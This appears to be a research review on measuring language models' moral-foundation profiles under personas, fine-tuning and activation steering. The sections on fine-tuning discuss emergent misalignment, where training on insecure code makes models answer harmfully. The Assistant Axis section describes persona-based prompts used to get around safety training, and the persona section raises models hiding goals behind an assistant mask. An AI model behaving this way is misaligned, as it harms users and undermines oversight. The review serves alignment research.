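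The study's moral result is weaker than its headline claim. The researchers excluded one model from the comparison because it didn't follow the task instructions, and with 16 models a correlation must be at least about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. If most models score high on care, there is also little variation in scores to compare with the models' advice. The researchers chose not to use personas because the results might depend on which ones they picked, and because it is unclear whether a model should count as one individual or as a population.

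### Moral profiles in a voting guide

Two bachelor's theses from 2026 come closer to the question, because their prompts assign the model a moral profile that it then has to apply. They should carry less weight than peer-reviewed research.

In *Moral Priming*, Kwakernaak (2026), a student at Leiden University, tested how moral descriptions of voters affect the answers models give on their behalf. The test used StemWijzer, a Dutch voting guide that matches users with parties based on whether they answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" to 30 political statements. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote short first-person descriptions of undecided voters, one for each of the 31 combinations of the five foundations and one neutral, in five versions each, for a total of 160 voters. The descriptions implied moral concerns without naming them. For example, an authority voter values order and wants the government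 to do its job properly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3 each filled in the guide for all 160 voters, in Dutch and without seeing party names.

The moral descriptions changed the answers. Voters who valued only care or fairness received similar answers, which usually matched GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of green and labour parties. Voters who valued only loyalty, authority or purity received different answers, close to those of other parties. The models therefore linked the individualizing and binding foundations to different politics, as moral foundations theory does.

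The PVV, an anti-immigration party, was among the three best matches for 96 of Gemini's 160 voters but for only 46 to 53 of each other model's voters. The thesis's discussion attributes this pattern to Mistral, but its table shows it for Gemini. Claude answered "neutral" to 35% of the statements and Grok to only 10%.

The answers also depended on the wording. With "disagree" scored as −1, "neutral" as 0 and "agree" as 1, the average variance between versions of the same voter was 0.12 for Claude and 0.25 for Grok. For comparison, four "agree" answers and one "neutral" to the same statement give a variance of 0.16. The variance was lowest for care-only voters, at 0.06, and about four times as high for loyalty-only voters. The models apparently associate care with more definite positions on Dutch politics than they do loyalty.

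These results show that models can translate moral concerns into political positions, which matters if voters ask chatbots for advice. But the models were predicting what someone else would say, and the guide is itself a questionnaire. Kwakernaak didn't give the models the MFQ, so we don't know whether the descriptions that changed the political answers most would also change the MFQ scores most.

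### Stated values and chosen actions

The other thesis, *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* by Lekkerkerker (2026) of Delft University of Technology, tested whether moral profiles make a model's actions agree with its stated values. It used the small open-weight models Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each prompt set each of six foundations (the usual five plus liberty) to HIGH or LOW and listed words associated with each foundation. Lekkerkerker compared the 64 resulting profiles with a no-profile condition.

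Each of the 616 scenarios was based on one of 56 values, such as equality or politeness, from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. In one task the model rated how much it agreed with the value, and in the other it chose one of six actions, ranging from strongly in line with the value to strongly against it.

| Model | Pairs in which the stated view and the action conflicted | Profiles that reduced conflicts | Profiles that brought ratings and actions closer |
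|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13% | 16 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 13 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72% | 45 of 64 | 39 of 64 |

In 97% of Qwen's conflicts, the model rejected a value when asked and then chose an action that served it, which is not what people usually mean by hypocrisy. Lekkerkerker points out that Qwen had the most room to improve, so a profile could easily reduce its conflicts.

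The thesis also reports an F1 score, on which Qwen scores best and Gemma worst, the reverse of the order in the table. This score measures only how well the two tasks match on "disagree" answers, and Gemma rarely disagreed, so the direct count of conflicts is the better measure.

The profiles clearly influenced some answers. In at least one model, agreement with equality switched on and off with the care and fairness settings. Other values, such as loyalty and social order, stayed at about the same place in the ranking of gaps under every profile. The models were told explicitly which foundations to value, but their stated values and actions still differed, which suggests that models this small can't apply a moral profile reliably. We can't infer much from this about the much larger models that companies deploy. The stated values were Schwartz's, so the thesis doesn't test whether MFQ scores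 predict actions.

### Personas and decisions in newer models

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) comes closest to measuring both moral profile and behavior in larger models. It gave personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, and had them decide who was to blame in moral dilemmas narrated by one of the people involved. All the models except Qwen3 blamed the narrator more than human judges did. Personas changed how much blame the narrator received, but didn't shift it to the other party. French personas blamed the narrator least and Chinese personas most.

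Moral foundation scores also differed between persona groups, but the differences between countries were not significant in every model. If a French persona assigns less blame than a Chinese one in a model where their scores are about the same, something other than the foundations is changing the verdict.

Political personas can also change which outcomes a model chooses. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) uses dilemmas about self-driving cars and reports significant changes in decisions under political personas, particularly in GPT-4o. A different decision doesn't show which moral concern changed, and small details such as option labels can flip choices in these dilemmas too.

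*The Personality Illusion* (2025) measured models' agreeableness and self-regulation by questionnaire and compared the scores with their sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and risk-taking. People with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, but in models with no special persona the links between questionnaire scores and behaviour were weak or absent. The study then assigned agreeable and self-regulated personas, using three styles of prompt, and measured the questionnaire answers and the behaviour again. The same design with the MFQ in place of the personality scales would nearly supply the missing test of whether a shifted moral profile changes what a model does.

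*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) is a modern counterpart to the donation task. It measures behaviour with the dictator game, in which one player receives money and alone decides how much to share. It tests how giving changes with the system prompt and with neutral rewordings of the task, so researchers can compare the effect of a persona with the effect of phrasing.

A search in October 2026 found no study that gives current models the MFQ under a range of personas and then tests whether the scores predict the same personas' decisions, though it may have missed one.

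### Telling moral weighting from obedience

A persona prompt could change a model's decisions in two ways. It could shift how much weight the model gives to a foundation such as loyalty in general, which would affect both its MFQ scores and its decisions. Or the model could follow the prompt's wording separately in each task, without any shared weighting. These two possibilities predict different decisions in cases the prompt doesn't mention, as with the loyalty prompt from the donation experiment.

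| Decision | If loyalty carries more weight | If the model is acting out "sacrifice" |
|---|---|---|
| Give to a charity for the country's veterans | Gives more | Gives more |
| Give to children in another country | Little change, or gives less | Gives more |
| Report a relative who has committed fraud | Reports less often | Little change |

Save the Children works around the world, so a larger donation to it fits the "sacrifice" explanation at least as well as the loyalty one.

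Researchers would also need personas that don't specify the moral values being measured. Giving a model a persona with an instruction to value authority mainly tests whether the model follows instructions. Andersen and Dichas left one of their Nordic personas out of their comparison with Norwegians because its text directly mentioned the moral foundations. Costa and colleagues' 100 personas are better suited because almost none of them mention morality, and 100 is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2.

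Each persona would answer the MFQ in one set of conversations and make decisions in another, so that the model couldn't match its decisions to ratings it had already given. The decisions should look like ordinary requests. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) criticizes earlier behavioural tests for staying too close to questionnaires, and treats it as a weakness of human questionnaires that their items make clear what they measure. A simple analysis would then be

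$$D_{pt} = a_t + \sum_f b_{tf}\,M_{pf} + c_t\,G_{pt} + e_{pt}$$

where $D_{pt}$ is the decision of persona $p$ on task $t$ and $M_{pf}$ is the persona's score on foundation $f$, minus its average rating so that a general tendency to agree drops out. $G_{pt}$ is what human readers who see only the persona description expect that person to do, $a_t$ is the baseline for the task, and $e_{pt}$ is the remaining error. If the model only acts out the description, $G$ should predict the decisions and the scores should add little. If the scores still matter, and the matching foundation matters most, the persona has probably changed a weighting that the model uses in both tasks.

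Comparing models would give a further check. Suppose GPT-4.1 scores higher on authority than Claude when both play the Christmas traditionalist. If GPT-4.1 also defers more to a boss in that role, the persona description can't explain the difference, because both models received the same one.

Even a clear result would not show whether the model has taken on different values or is only predicting what someone with those values would do, because its decisions would be the same in both cases while the persona is in the prompt. To find out whether a profile can affect behaviour without a persona prompt, researchers have to change the model itself.

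## Fine-tuning experiments and measurements inside the model

Unlike a persona prompt, fine-tuning changes the model itself, by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can make a model misbehave broadly, a side effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

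### Training on insecure code

Costa and Vicente tested how fine-tuning on insecure code changes answers given in character. They compared three versions of each of four model families (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5): the original, one fine-tuned on Betley's insecure code, and one fine-tuned on matching examples of secure code. The secure version is a control because it had the same kind of training without the harmful content. All 12 versions answered the MFQ-30 under the 100 personas from the earlier ranking, ten times per question.

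After fine-tuning on insecure code, S rose by 70% on average and R fell by 75%. R also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, which means that much of the lost repeatability comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind. The two falls differ more than the percentages suggest, because R is the reciprocal of the repeat deviation. In a single model, the deviation grows 2.5 times when R falls by 60% and four times when R falls by 75%.

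An earlier version of the paper gives figures for three of the four families and for DeepSeek V3.1, which the researchers later excluded. The table converts R into repeat deviations, in points on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Model | S, original | S, secure code | S, insecure code | Repeat deviation, original | Repeat deviation, secure code | Repeat deviation, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
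| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.68 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3, fine-tuning on secure code alone produced between a third and three fifths of the increase in repeat deviation. S, however, rose only after fine-tuning on insecure code.

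After training on insecure code, DeepSeek V3.1 answered almost every open-ended question with code, so only 18 of its 240 answers could be scored for misalignment. The version trained on secure code had also deteriorated, and Costa and Vicente concluded that the model was sensitive to fine-tuning in general. That is a fair reason to exclude it, but they did so after seeing its results, and the exclusion affects the average rise in S. The earlier version of their paper, which included DeepSeek, reported an average rise of 55%.

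### Collapse or caricature

Costa and Vicente propose that emergent misalignment may come with "persona-model collapse", a loss of the ability to simulate characters, tell them apart and keep each one consistent. A fall in R fits this proposal. A rise in S seems to count against it, because S is meant to measure how well a model tells characters apart.

They argue that the extra spread is unhealthy, and the best evidence is the distribution of ratings. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale, 0 or 5, rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. S would reach its maximum of 2.5 if half the personas answered 0 to every question and the other half answered 5. GPT-4o reached 1.68, about two thirds of that maximum. Variation between repeated answers can't explain the high S. Even if all of that variation came from a few questions on which the model flipped between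 0 and 5, removing it would lower S only to about 1.65.

S alone is a poor sign of damage, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an S of 1.04 without being trained on insecure code, not far below GPT-4.1's 1.13 after that training. A badly damaged model can also have an ordinary S, because S shrinks when nearly all answers are the same. This shrinking happened to DeepSeek V3.1, which gave a 5 in 75% of its answers after training on insecure code, up from 32% before.

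The word "collapse" also seems too strong for these numbers. The ratio of S to the repeat deviation measures how far apart the personas are relative to noise. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it is 5.5 for GPT-4.1, 5.1 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Qwen3, compared with less than 3 for the unmodified DeepSeek V3. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the ratio is higher after insecure code than after secure code. The persona description still strongly affects the answers, but the answers it produces are now extreme.

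That leaves open a milder interpretation, in which insecure training exaggerates every persona's answers. If the Christmas traditionalist used to rate an authority item 4 and the statistician 2, and they now answer 5 and 0, their order is unchanged, whereas collapse would scramble it. Researchers could check this by correlating the 100 persona averages on each question before and after fine-tuning.

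### Checks with other tests

To check whether insecure training had simply made the models worse at everything, Costa and Vicente added two controls: repeated runs of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and a lookup task that tests whether a model can follow an instruction. These controls can expose a general loss of ability, but they are less informative about rating scales, because a question about how much one values loyalty has no correct answer, unlike an exam question.

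The researchers also repeated the persona procedure with the BFI-44, a 44-item questionnaire on five broad personality traits, such as extroversion. Most of its items have no moral content, so a change that also appears on them reflects how a model plays characters and uses a scale. The "moral" in "moral susceptibility" (S) would then describe only the questions, not anything specifically moral in the model.

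### What fine-tuning does to the pre-training claim

The rise in S after fine-tuning on insecure code is evidence against the idea that pre-training alone fixes S. Insecure code is abnormal training, however, and could break things that ordinary post-training leaves alone. The secure control weakens this objection, because harmless code also changed S in GPT-4.1, lowering it from 0.82 to 0.66 (standard errors 0.04 and 0.03). One short round of harmless training moved the model across almost the whole range covered by 13 of the 15 models in the original ranking.

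Nearly all of that drop was on care and fairness, where S fell from about 0.6 to about 0.15. The secure version of GPT-4.1 scores 4.88 on care and 5.00 on fairness with no persona, and it seems to give those same ratings whichever persona it plays. Fine-tuning on secure code hardly changed S in GPT-4o and Qwen3.

### Scores near the top of the scale

Costa and Vicente also gave the questionnaire to each version with no persona. The table shows the individualizing-binding gap calculated from their scores. The last column is for the original models playing eight unpleasant characters that GPT-5.4 wrote for the study, including a corrupt gang enforcer, a vengeful prison guard and a fanatical purity preacher.

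| Model | Original | Secure code | Insecure code | Original model playing toxic characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 2.7 | −0.1 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −2.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code nearly closed the gap between care and fairness, which stayed above 4, and loyalty, authority and purity, which rose towards the same level. GPT-4o's authority score went from 2.35 to 5.00. These increases more likely reflect a tendency to agree with everything than a sharp turn to the political right. Qwen3.5 was an exception, since it kept a differentiated profile with lower purity.

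The toxic characters scored very differently, with care and fairness at or below about 1. Costa and Vicente take this as evidence against a rival account, in which insecure training makes the model adopt a villainous character familiar from its training text. But the eight character descriptions include phrases such as "sees compassion as weakness", so low care scores were almost guaranteed. The comparison rules out only openly villainous characters, because a con artist would claim to care about suffering and might well agree with everything else on the questionnaire too.

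### Wrong trivia, and training back

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's moral profile changes back when its fine-tuning is reversed. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then realigned the models by training them on the correct answers or on secure code. At each stage, the models responded to each MFQ-2 statement ten times.

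The paper's scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, where −0.5 appears to mean full endorsement of the foundation. If so, they convert to the usual 1-to-5 ratings. These are the results for the full-size GPT-4.1.

| Foundation | Original | After wrong trivia | Then correct trivia | After insecure code | Then secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Equality | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
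| Proportionality | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Loyalty | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Authority | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Purity | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The model originally endorsed care, proportionality and authority and rejected equality and purity, but fine-tuning it on wrong trivia answers reversed this profile. Subtracting each original score from 6, which flips the scale, predicts the new scores to within about 0.4 points on average. The model may not have acquired a new moral outlook. It had practised giving wrong answers 800 times and may have done the same on the questionnaire, where a low rating for care is the wrong answer for a model that normally rates it at 5.

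Training on insecure code instead raised all six scores above 4. Vaugrante and colleagues call the code models' results inconsistent, but the results match what Costa and Vicente found in GPT-4.1 with the older questionnaire. Both kinds of training made the model more harmful but produced nearly opposite moral profiles, so no single profile identifies a misaligned model.

Realignment restored most of the full-size model's profile, though loyalty stayed almost a point above its original score after training on secure code. The smaller models' profiles recovered less. After training on the correct trivia, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 4.6 or higher on all six foundations, well above its original profile. So ratings near the top of the scale can also follow training on harmless data, at least in a model previously trained on harmful data.

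Vaugrante and colleagues consider some MFQ-2 items ambiguous and think this adds noise to models' profiles. They also report that code models often gave random or off-task output. They therefore also asked the models to describe themselves directly by placing themselves between opposites, such as care and harm, in four different formats. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the full-size GPT-4.1 showed almost no preference between the opposites, even though it agreed with nearly every statement on the MFQ-2.

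### A direction for the Assistant

All these experiments use a model's answers to infer what has changed in it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) instead examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing each token. At a given layer, the activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Other research has found that some concepts correspond to directions in this space, and the paper tests whether the assistant persona does too.

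The study used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles set by system prompts, from a reviewer to a ghost, and answered 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. Another model judged the answers and discarded those that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role, which gave one point per role, or two if the model played the role fully in some answers and only partly in others.

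Principal component analysis of these points finds the directions along which they differ most. The first direction is much the same in all three models, with roles such as bard and ghost at one end and evaluator and consultant at the other. The models' answers with no role lie about 3% of the range from the consultant end. On the next nine directions, these answers fall somewhere in the middle.

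The Assistant Axis itself has a simpler definition, the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{a}_k$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar{a}_k$ is the average for role $k$, counting only the answers that played the role fully. A model's position on the axis is the projection of its current activations onto $v$.

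To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of $v$ to the activations while the models were writing. A moderate push away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt the character they were told to play. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally introduced itself as Qwen, but after the push it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training.

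Ordinary conversation also moves a model along the axis. The researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like talks and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model can therefore return to the Assistant range quickly. After a prompt had cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, a few requests for practical explanations brought it back, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of its attempts.

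The further a role prompt moved a model from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often it complied with a harmful request on the next turn (r between 0.39 and 0.52). Keeping activations from falling below a typical value on the axis cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60%, with little or no loss on tests of ability.

Most of this structure seems to come from pre-training. In Gemma, whose pre-trained version is also public, the first three directions were nearly the same before and after post-training, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 (1 would be identical). This comparison somewhat overstates the similarity, because the researchers fed the pre-trained model text that the post-trained one had written, and activations depend heavily on the text. But pushing pre-trained models along the axis also made them describe themselves as therapists and consultants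 more often. This supports part of Costa and colleagues' view of S, that a model learns the differences between characters in pre-training. Fine-tuning can still change how strongly those differences show up in the model's ratings.

### Counting the directions that personas use

If different personas occupy different points in activation space, one can ask how many directions they really use. Lu and colleagues counted how many principal components it takes to explain 70% of the variance between roles: 4 in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Costa and Vicente used the participation ratio, an effective number of directions that doesn't depend on a cut-off:

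$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the persona points along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is 4 if the personas vary equally along four directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variance lies along one.

Persona-model collapse predicts that the ratio should fall after insecure training, because the model would have fewer ways of representing a character as distinct. The ratio could fall even if S rose. Suppose the variance is 4 along each of four directions in the original model, and 30, 1, 1 and 1 after fine-tuning. The total variance has roughly doubled, from 16 to 33, while the participation ratio has dropped from 4 to about 1.2. The characters would be further apart than before but would differ mainly in one way, perhaps in whether they agree with everything or reject everything.

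Costa and Vicente compared persona representations in only one model family, and they report the results as relative changes, not absolute numbers of directions. They computed their uncertainty intervals by resampling the personas, so the intervals reflect how much the result depends on the choice of personas, but not how much it would vary if they fine-tuned the same model again.

### From directions to moral profiles

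Lu and colleagues did not measure moral foundations, so their results don't show how a position on the Assistant Axis relates to care or purity scores. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant on this axis, yet the demon prompt leads to more harmful answers, which suggests that other directions carry at least part of the moral difference. One candidate is the third direction in Qwen, which has caregivers and healers at one end and hackers and smugglers at the other, but the researchers inferred its meaning from the list of roles and did not test it.

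Results for two of the 100 personas suggest that the axis and the moral profile may still be related. The skeptical statistician, who resembles the analysts and reviewers near the Assistant end, had nearly the same gap as the models with no persona, while the Christmas traditionalist reversed it. Two examples can't establish a relationship, and the two studies used different models.

Researchers could test this properly with an open-weight model. They could record each persona's position on the axis and its five foundation scores, and measure how well the position predicts the scores. They could then push the model along the axis with no persona in the prompt and give it the questionnaire at each step. If care and fairness fell steadily towards the other scores as the model moved away from the Assistant end, the usual liberal-looking profile would depend on the model being in its assistant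 role. If all five scores instead drifted to the middle or top of the scale, the push would have changed how the model fills in questionnaires.

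## Is the default assistant profile a baseline?

Researchers who call the default profile a baseline can mean three things. They may mean that it describes how the model behaves in ordinary use. They may use it as a zero point for measuring how far a persona moves the scores. Or they may take it to show the model's own values and treat every persona answer as acting. The default profile can be suitable for one of these uses but not another, so each needs its own test.

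### A zero point for measuring shifts

A zero point has to be reproducible and the same for every persona, but it doesn't have to be neutral or typical. Many comparisons don't need a zero point. The difference between the Christmas traditionalist's scores and the skeptical statistician's is the same whatever profile a researcher subtracts from both. Moral susceptibility (S) uses each persona's distance from the average persona, so it doesn't depend on the default profile.

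The choice of baseline can change which way a persona appears to move a model. In the version of the 100-persona test that includes the GPT-5 family, the gap for the fan of the game Arknights (1.53) lies between the default's (1.93) and the average persona's (1.41). This persona therefore makes the models look less liberal than the default does, but slightly more liberal than the average persona does.

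The default also has a location of its own among the personas. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compared a model's answers about cultural values under American personas, Saudi personas and no persona. If $a$ and $s$ are the average answers of the American and Saudi personas and $d$ is the default, the default's position on the line between them is

$$t = \frac{(d-a)\cdot(s-a)}{\lVert s-a\rVert^2}$$

where 0 is level with the American personas and 1 is level with the Saudi ones. The model, JEV, came out at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Its default was closer to the American personas in 15 of the 16 combinations of set-up and language. Along this line, a researcher who used the English default as the zero point would find that Saudi personas shift the model by 0.92 and American ones by only 0.08. That difference comes from where the default sits and says little about how strongly the model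 plays either role. The default wasn't simply an American persona, though. It was distinct from both groups, which is possible because $t$ ignores any distance off to the side of the line.

The default profile works as a baseline if the model's answers reflect the content of the questions and other neutral prompts give similar scores. But some models in the Norwegian study gave flat answers, and reversing the answer scale changed Gemma's default scores about as much as adding a persona did. Averaging over several neutral prompts is therefore safer than using a single one.

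### The case for a privileged default

The other two jobs ask more of the default. The argument that it can do them has four premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

1. Post-training aims at one character, the assistant persona.
2. Most conversations start with that character.
3. Activations set that character apart from the others a model can play.
4. A bare questionnaire prompt records that character's moral views.

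Developers do aim at one character. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* says that Anthropic made character training an explicit stage of its process with Claude 3. It treats a model's constitution, the document of principles behind such training, as an input to training, not a description of how the finished model behaves. A developer can also aim at honesty and helpfulness without deciding how much weight the character should put on purity. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory discussed below, human-like behaviour appears to be the default, not something developers must instil. The default assistant's loyalty and purity scores could therefore come from pre-training text or be a side effect of training for something else.

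Whether most conversations start with the assistant persona depends on the product. A researcher who studies role prompts told The Markup (2024), a technology news outlet, that nearly all commercial AI systems use system prompts. Many of these prompts probably reinforce the assistant persona, for example by calling the model a helpful assistant, so the persona may be the same as under an empty system prompt even if the MFQ scores differ. We don't know whether they do without a study that compares scores under an empty system prompt with scores under a product's own.

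Some products also tell the model about the user. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 13 language-country pairs. In one condition only the language changed. In the others, the prompt named the user's country, told the model to play someone from there, or asked how people there would answer. Country cues often shifted the answers substantially, though not always towards those of real people from that country. A default measured in English with an anonymous user may therefore not match the answers a user in another country gets.

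There is activation evidence for a default assistant persona, but Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to that persona's region of activation space. Consistent with this, the models drifted away from the region in therapy-like conversations and when asked to write in a particular voice, such as a rougher, more ironic one.

The MFQ has a fixed answer format, so it resembles the bounded, practical requests that keep a model in its assistant role. MFQ scores may therefore describe the assistant persona when it is most stable. People are more likely to bring up guilt, family or faith in the kind of conversation that makes a model drift from that persona. It is an open question whether the model's moral profile changes too.

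Some models' default answers can't serve as a baseline moral profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5's row of twos probably doesn't reflect its views on care or authority at all. If a developer trained the assistant to stay out of moral disputes, a refusal or midpoint answer can express the assistant persona, but it gives researchers no moral profile to report.

The default profile is therefore a fair description of how a model answers survey-like questions from an anonymous user, provided the model engages with them. It is still unclear how well the profile describes the model's behavior in other conversations.

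### The case that it is one persona among many

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot has no voice of its own and is "role-play all the way down". They describe a chatbot as a language model that continues a script. A hidden opening text describes a friendly assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model writes what someone who fits that description would plausibly say next. The role changes as the conversation adds to the description or overwrites it.

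Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their account with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the player asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. At any point, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and the model has a probability distribution over them that narrows as the conversation continues. On this account, a model has no single purity score of its own, just as the chatbot had no particular object in mind.

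The MFQ results fit this account in two ways. First, one model can produce very different profiles, including ones that put purity above care. Second, the default doesn't stand out among them. In the GPT-5 family data, the profile of the official who enforces fair-trade rules differs from the default by an average of only 0.18 points per foundation, and without labels, a reader couldn't tell which was the default. The MFQ can't show which profile is the model's own, because its questions are about what the respondent thinks and a model in character answers them as that character.

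Shanahan and colleagues discuss only the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Post-training may make a chatbot more fixed than the model in their guessing game, which doesn't commit to an object in advance. In Costa and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost identical ratings whenever the same persona got the same question, which is consistent with this. But the tests used a temperature of 0.1, which hides most of the other ratings the model might have given.

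Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to post-trained models. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, because predicting the next line of a speech or a story requires some model of the person speaking. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the assistant persona, and users mostly interact with it. They think it makes sense to discuss this character's values, as one might discuss those of a character in a novel, but are more doubtful about attributing values to the language model itself. If they are right, the default profile can at best describe the assistant persona's values.

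The assistant persona also seems to rely on the same internal mechanisms as the other characters. Marks and colleagues cite work that found internal features that are active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers strengthened these features, the assistant persona behaved the same way.

A prompt that doesn't describe a persona can still elicit one. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, and the model continued it as if it were part of a programming notebook file. The assistant persona appears because of the chat format, which MFQ prompts sent to chat models normally have even when they don't describe a persona.

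Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their theory explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the language model is neutral, like an operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. At the other end is the "masked shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, in which the model has alien goals of its own and uses the assistant persona as a mask.

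An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a router, a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If the model switches to Bob whenever someone asks about the 2024 Olympics, it can deny knowing about them without either character lying. Similarly, on the MFQ, one character might answer the questions about cruelty firmly, while a more cautious one gives midpoint answers about chastity. The default profile would then mix the answers of two characters and describe neither. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether a model has a router or a single character with those opinions.

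### How one character can still be special

The assistant persona can share machinery with other characters and still be special, just as someone who uses the same brain for five languages still has a first language. It could be special because it appears most often, because it is more stable than the others, or because training has changed the model around it.

The default assistant profile is worth measuring because it appears often, but its frequency is only weak evidence that its values are the model's own. A call-centre worker may follow a company script for most of the day without believing it.

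The evidence on the default profile's stability is mixed. In Münker's political test, excluding the outlier Qwen 72B, repeated answers varied as little under the liberal persona as with no persona. Fine-tuning can also change the default, as when GPT-4o's gap fell from 2.2 to −0.1 after training on insecure code.

Training gives the best support for treating the default profile as a baseline. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the model would have to calculate a probability for two dice, a task it prefers, and on tails it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

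Across 50 versions of this test, which varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, the model usually gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pre-trained model it came from gave each outcome about 50%. Post-training therefore produced preferences that affect text outside the assistant persona's own lines, which is hard to explain if that persona is only one role among many.

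Marks and colleagues point out that each view is consistent with the result. The language model may have acquired the preferences itself, it may have learned to write stories that turn out well for the assistant persona, or the persona's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. The test also measured only preferences between tasks, so it doesn't show that the weight on loyalty or purity spreads in the same way.

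Another study compared values that appear with and without a prompt. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took 26,334 real user queries and collected answers with an empty system prompt and with one that told the model to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values. In each condition, they subtracted the average activations of answers that didn't express the value from those of answers that did. This gave two directions per value:

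$$v = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r \in E} \bar{a}(r) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{r \in U} \bar{a}(r)$$

Here $E$ is the set of answers that expressed the value, $U$ is the set that didn't, and $\bar{a}(r)$ is the average activation over the tokens of answer $r$.

The two directions partly overlapped. The part found only in the prompted condition made models follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. The part found only with an empty system prompt made the wording of answers more varied. Unprompted values therefore aren't just another prompted role in these models, but much of the difference seems to concern instruction-following and wording more than what the model values. Han and colleagues call the unprompted values inherent, but they identify inherent values by using an empty system prompt, which already assumes that the values a model expresses without a system prompt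 are inherent.

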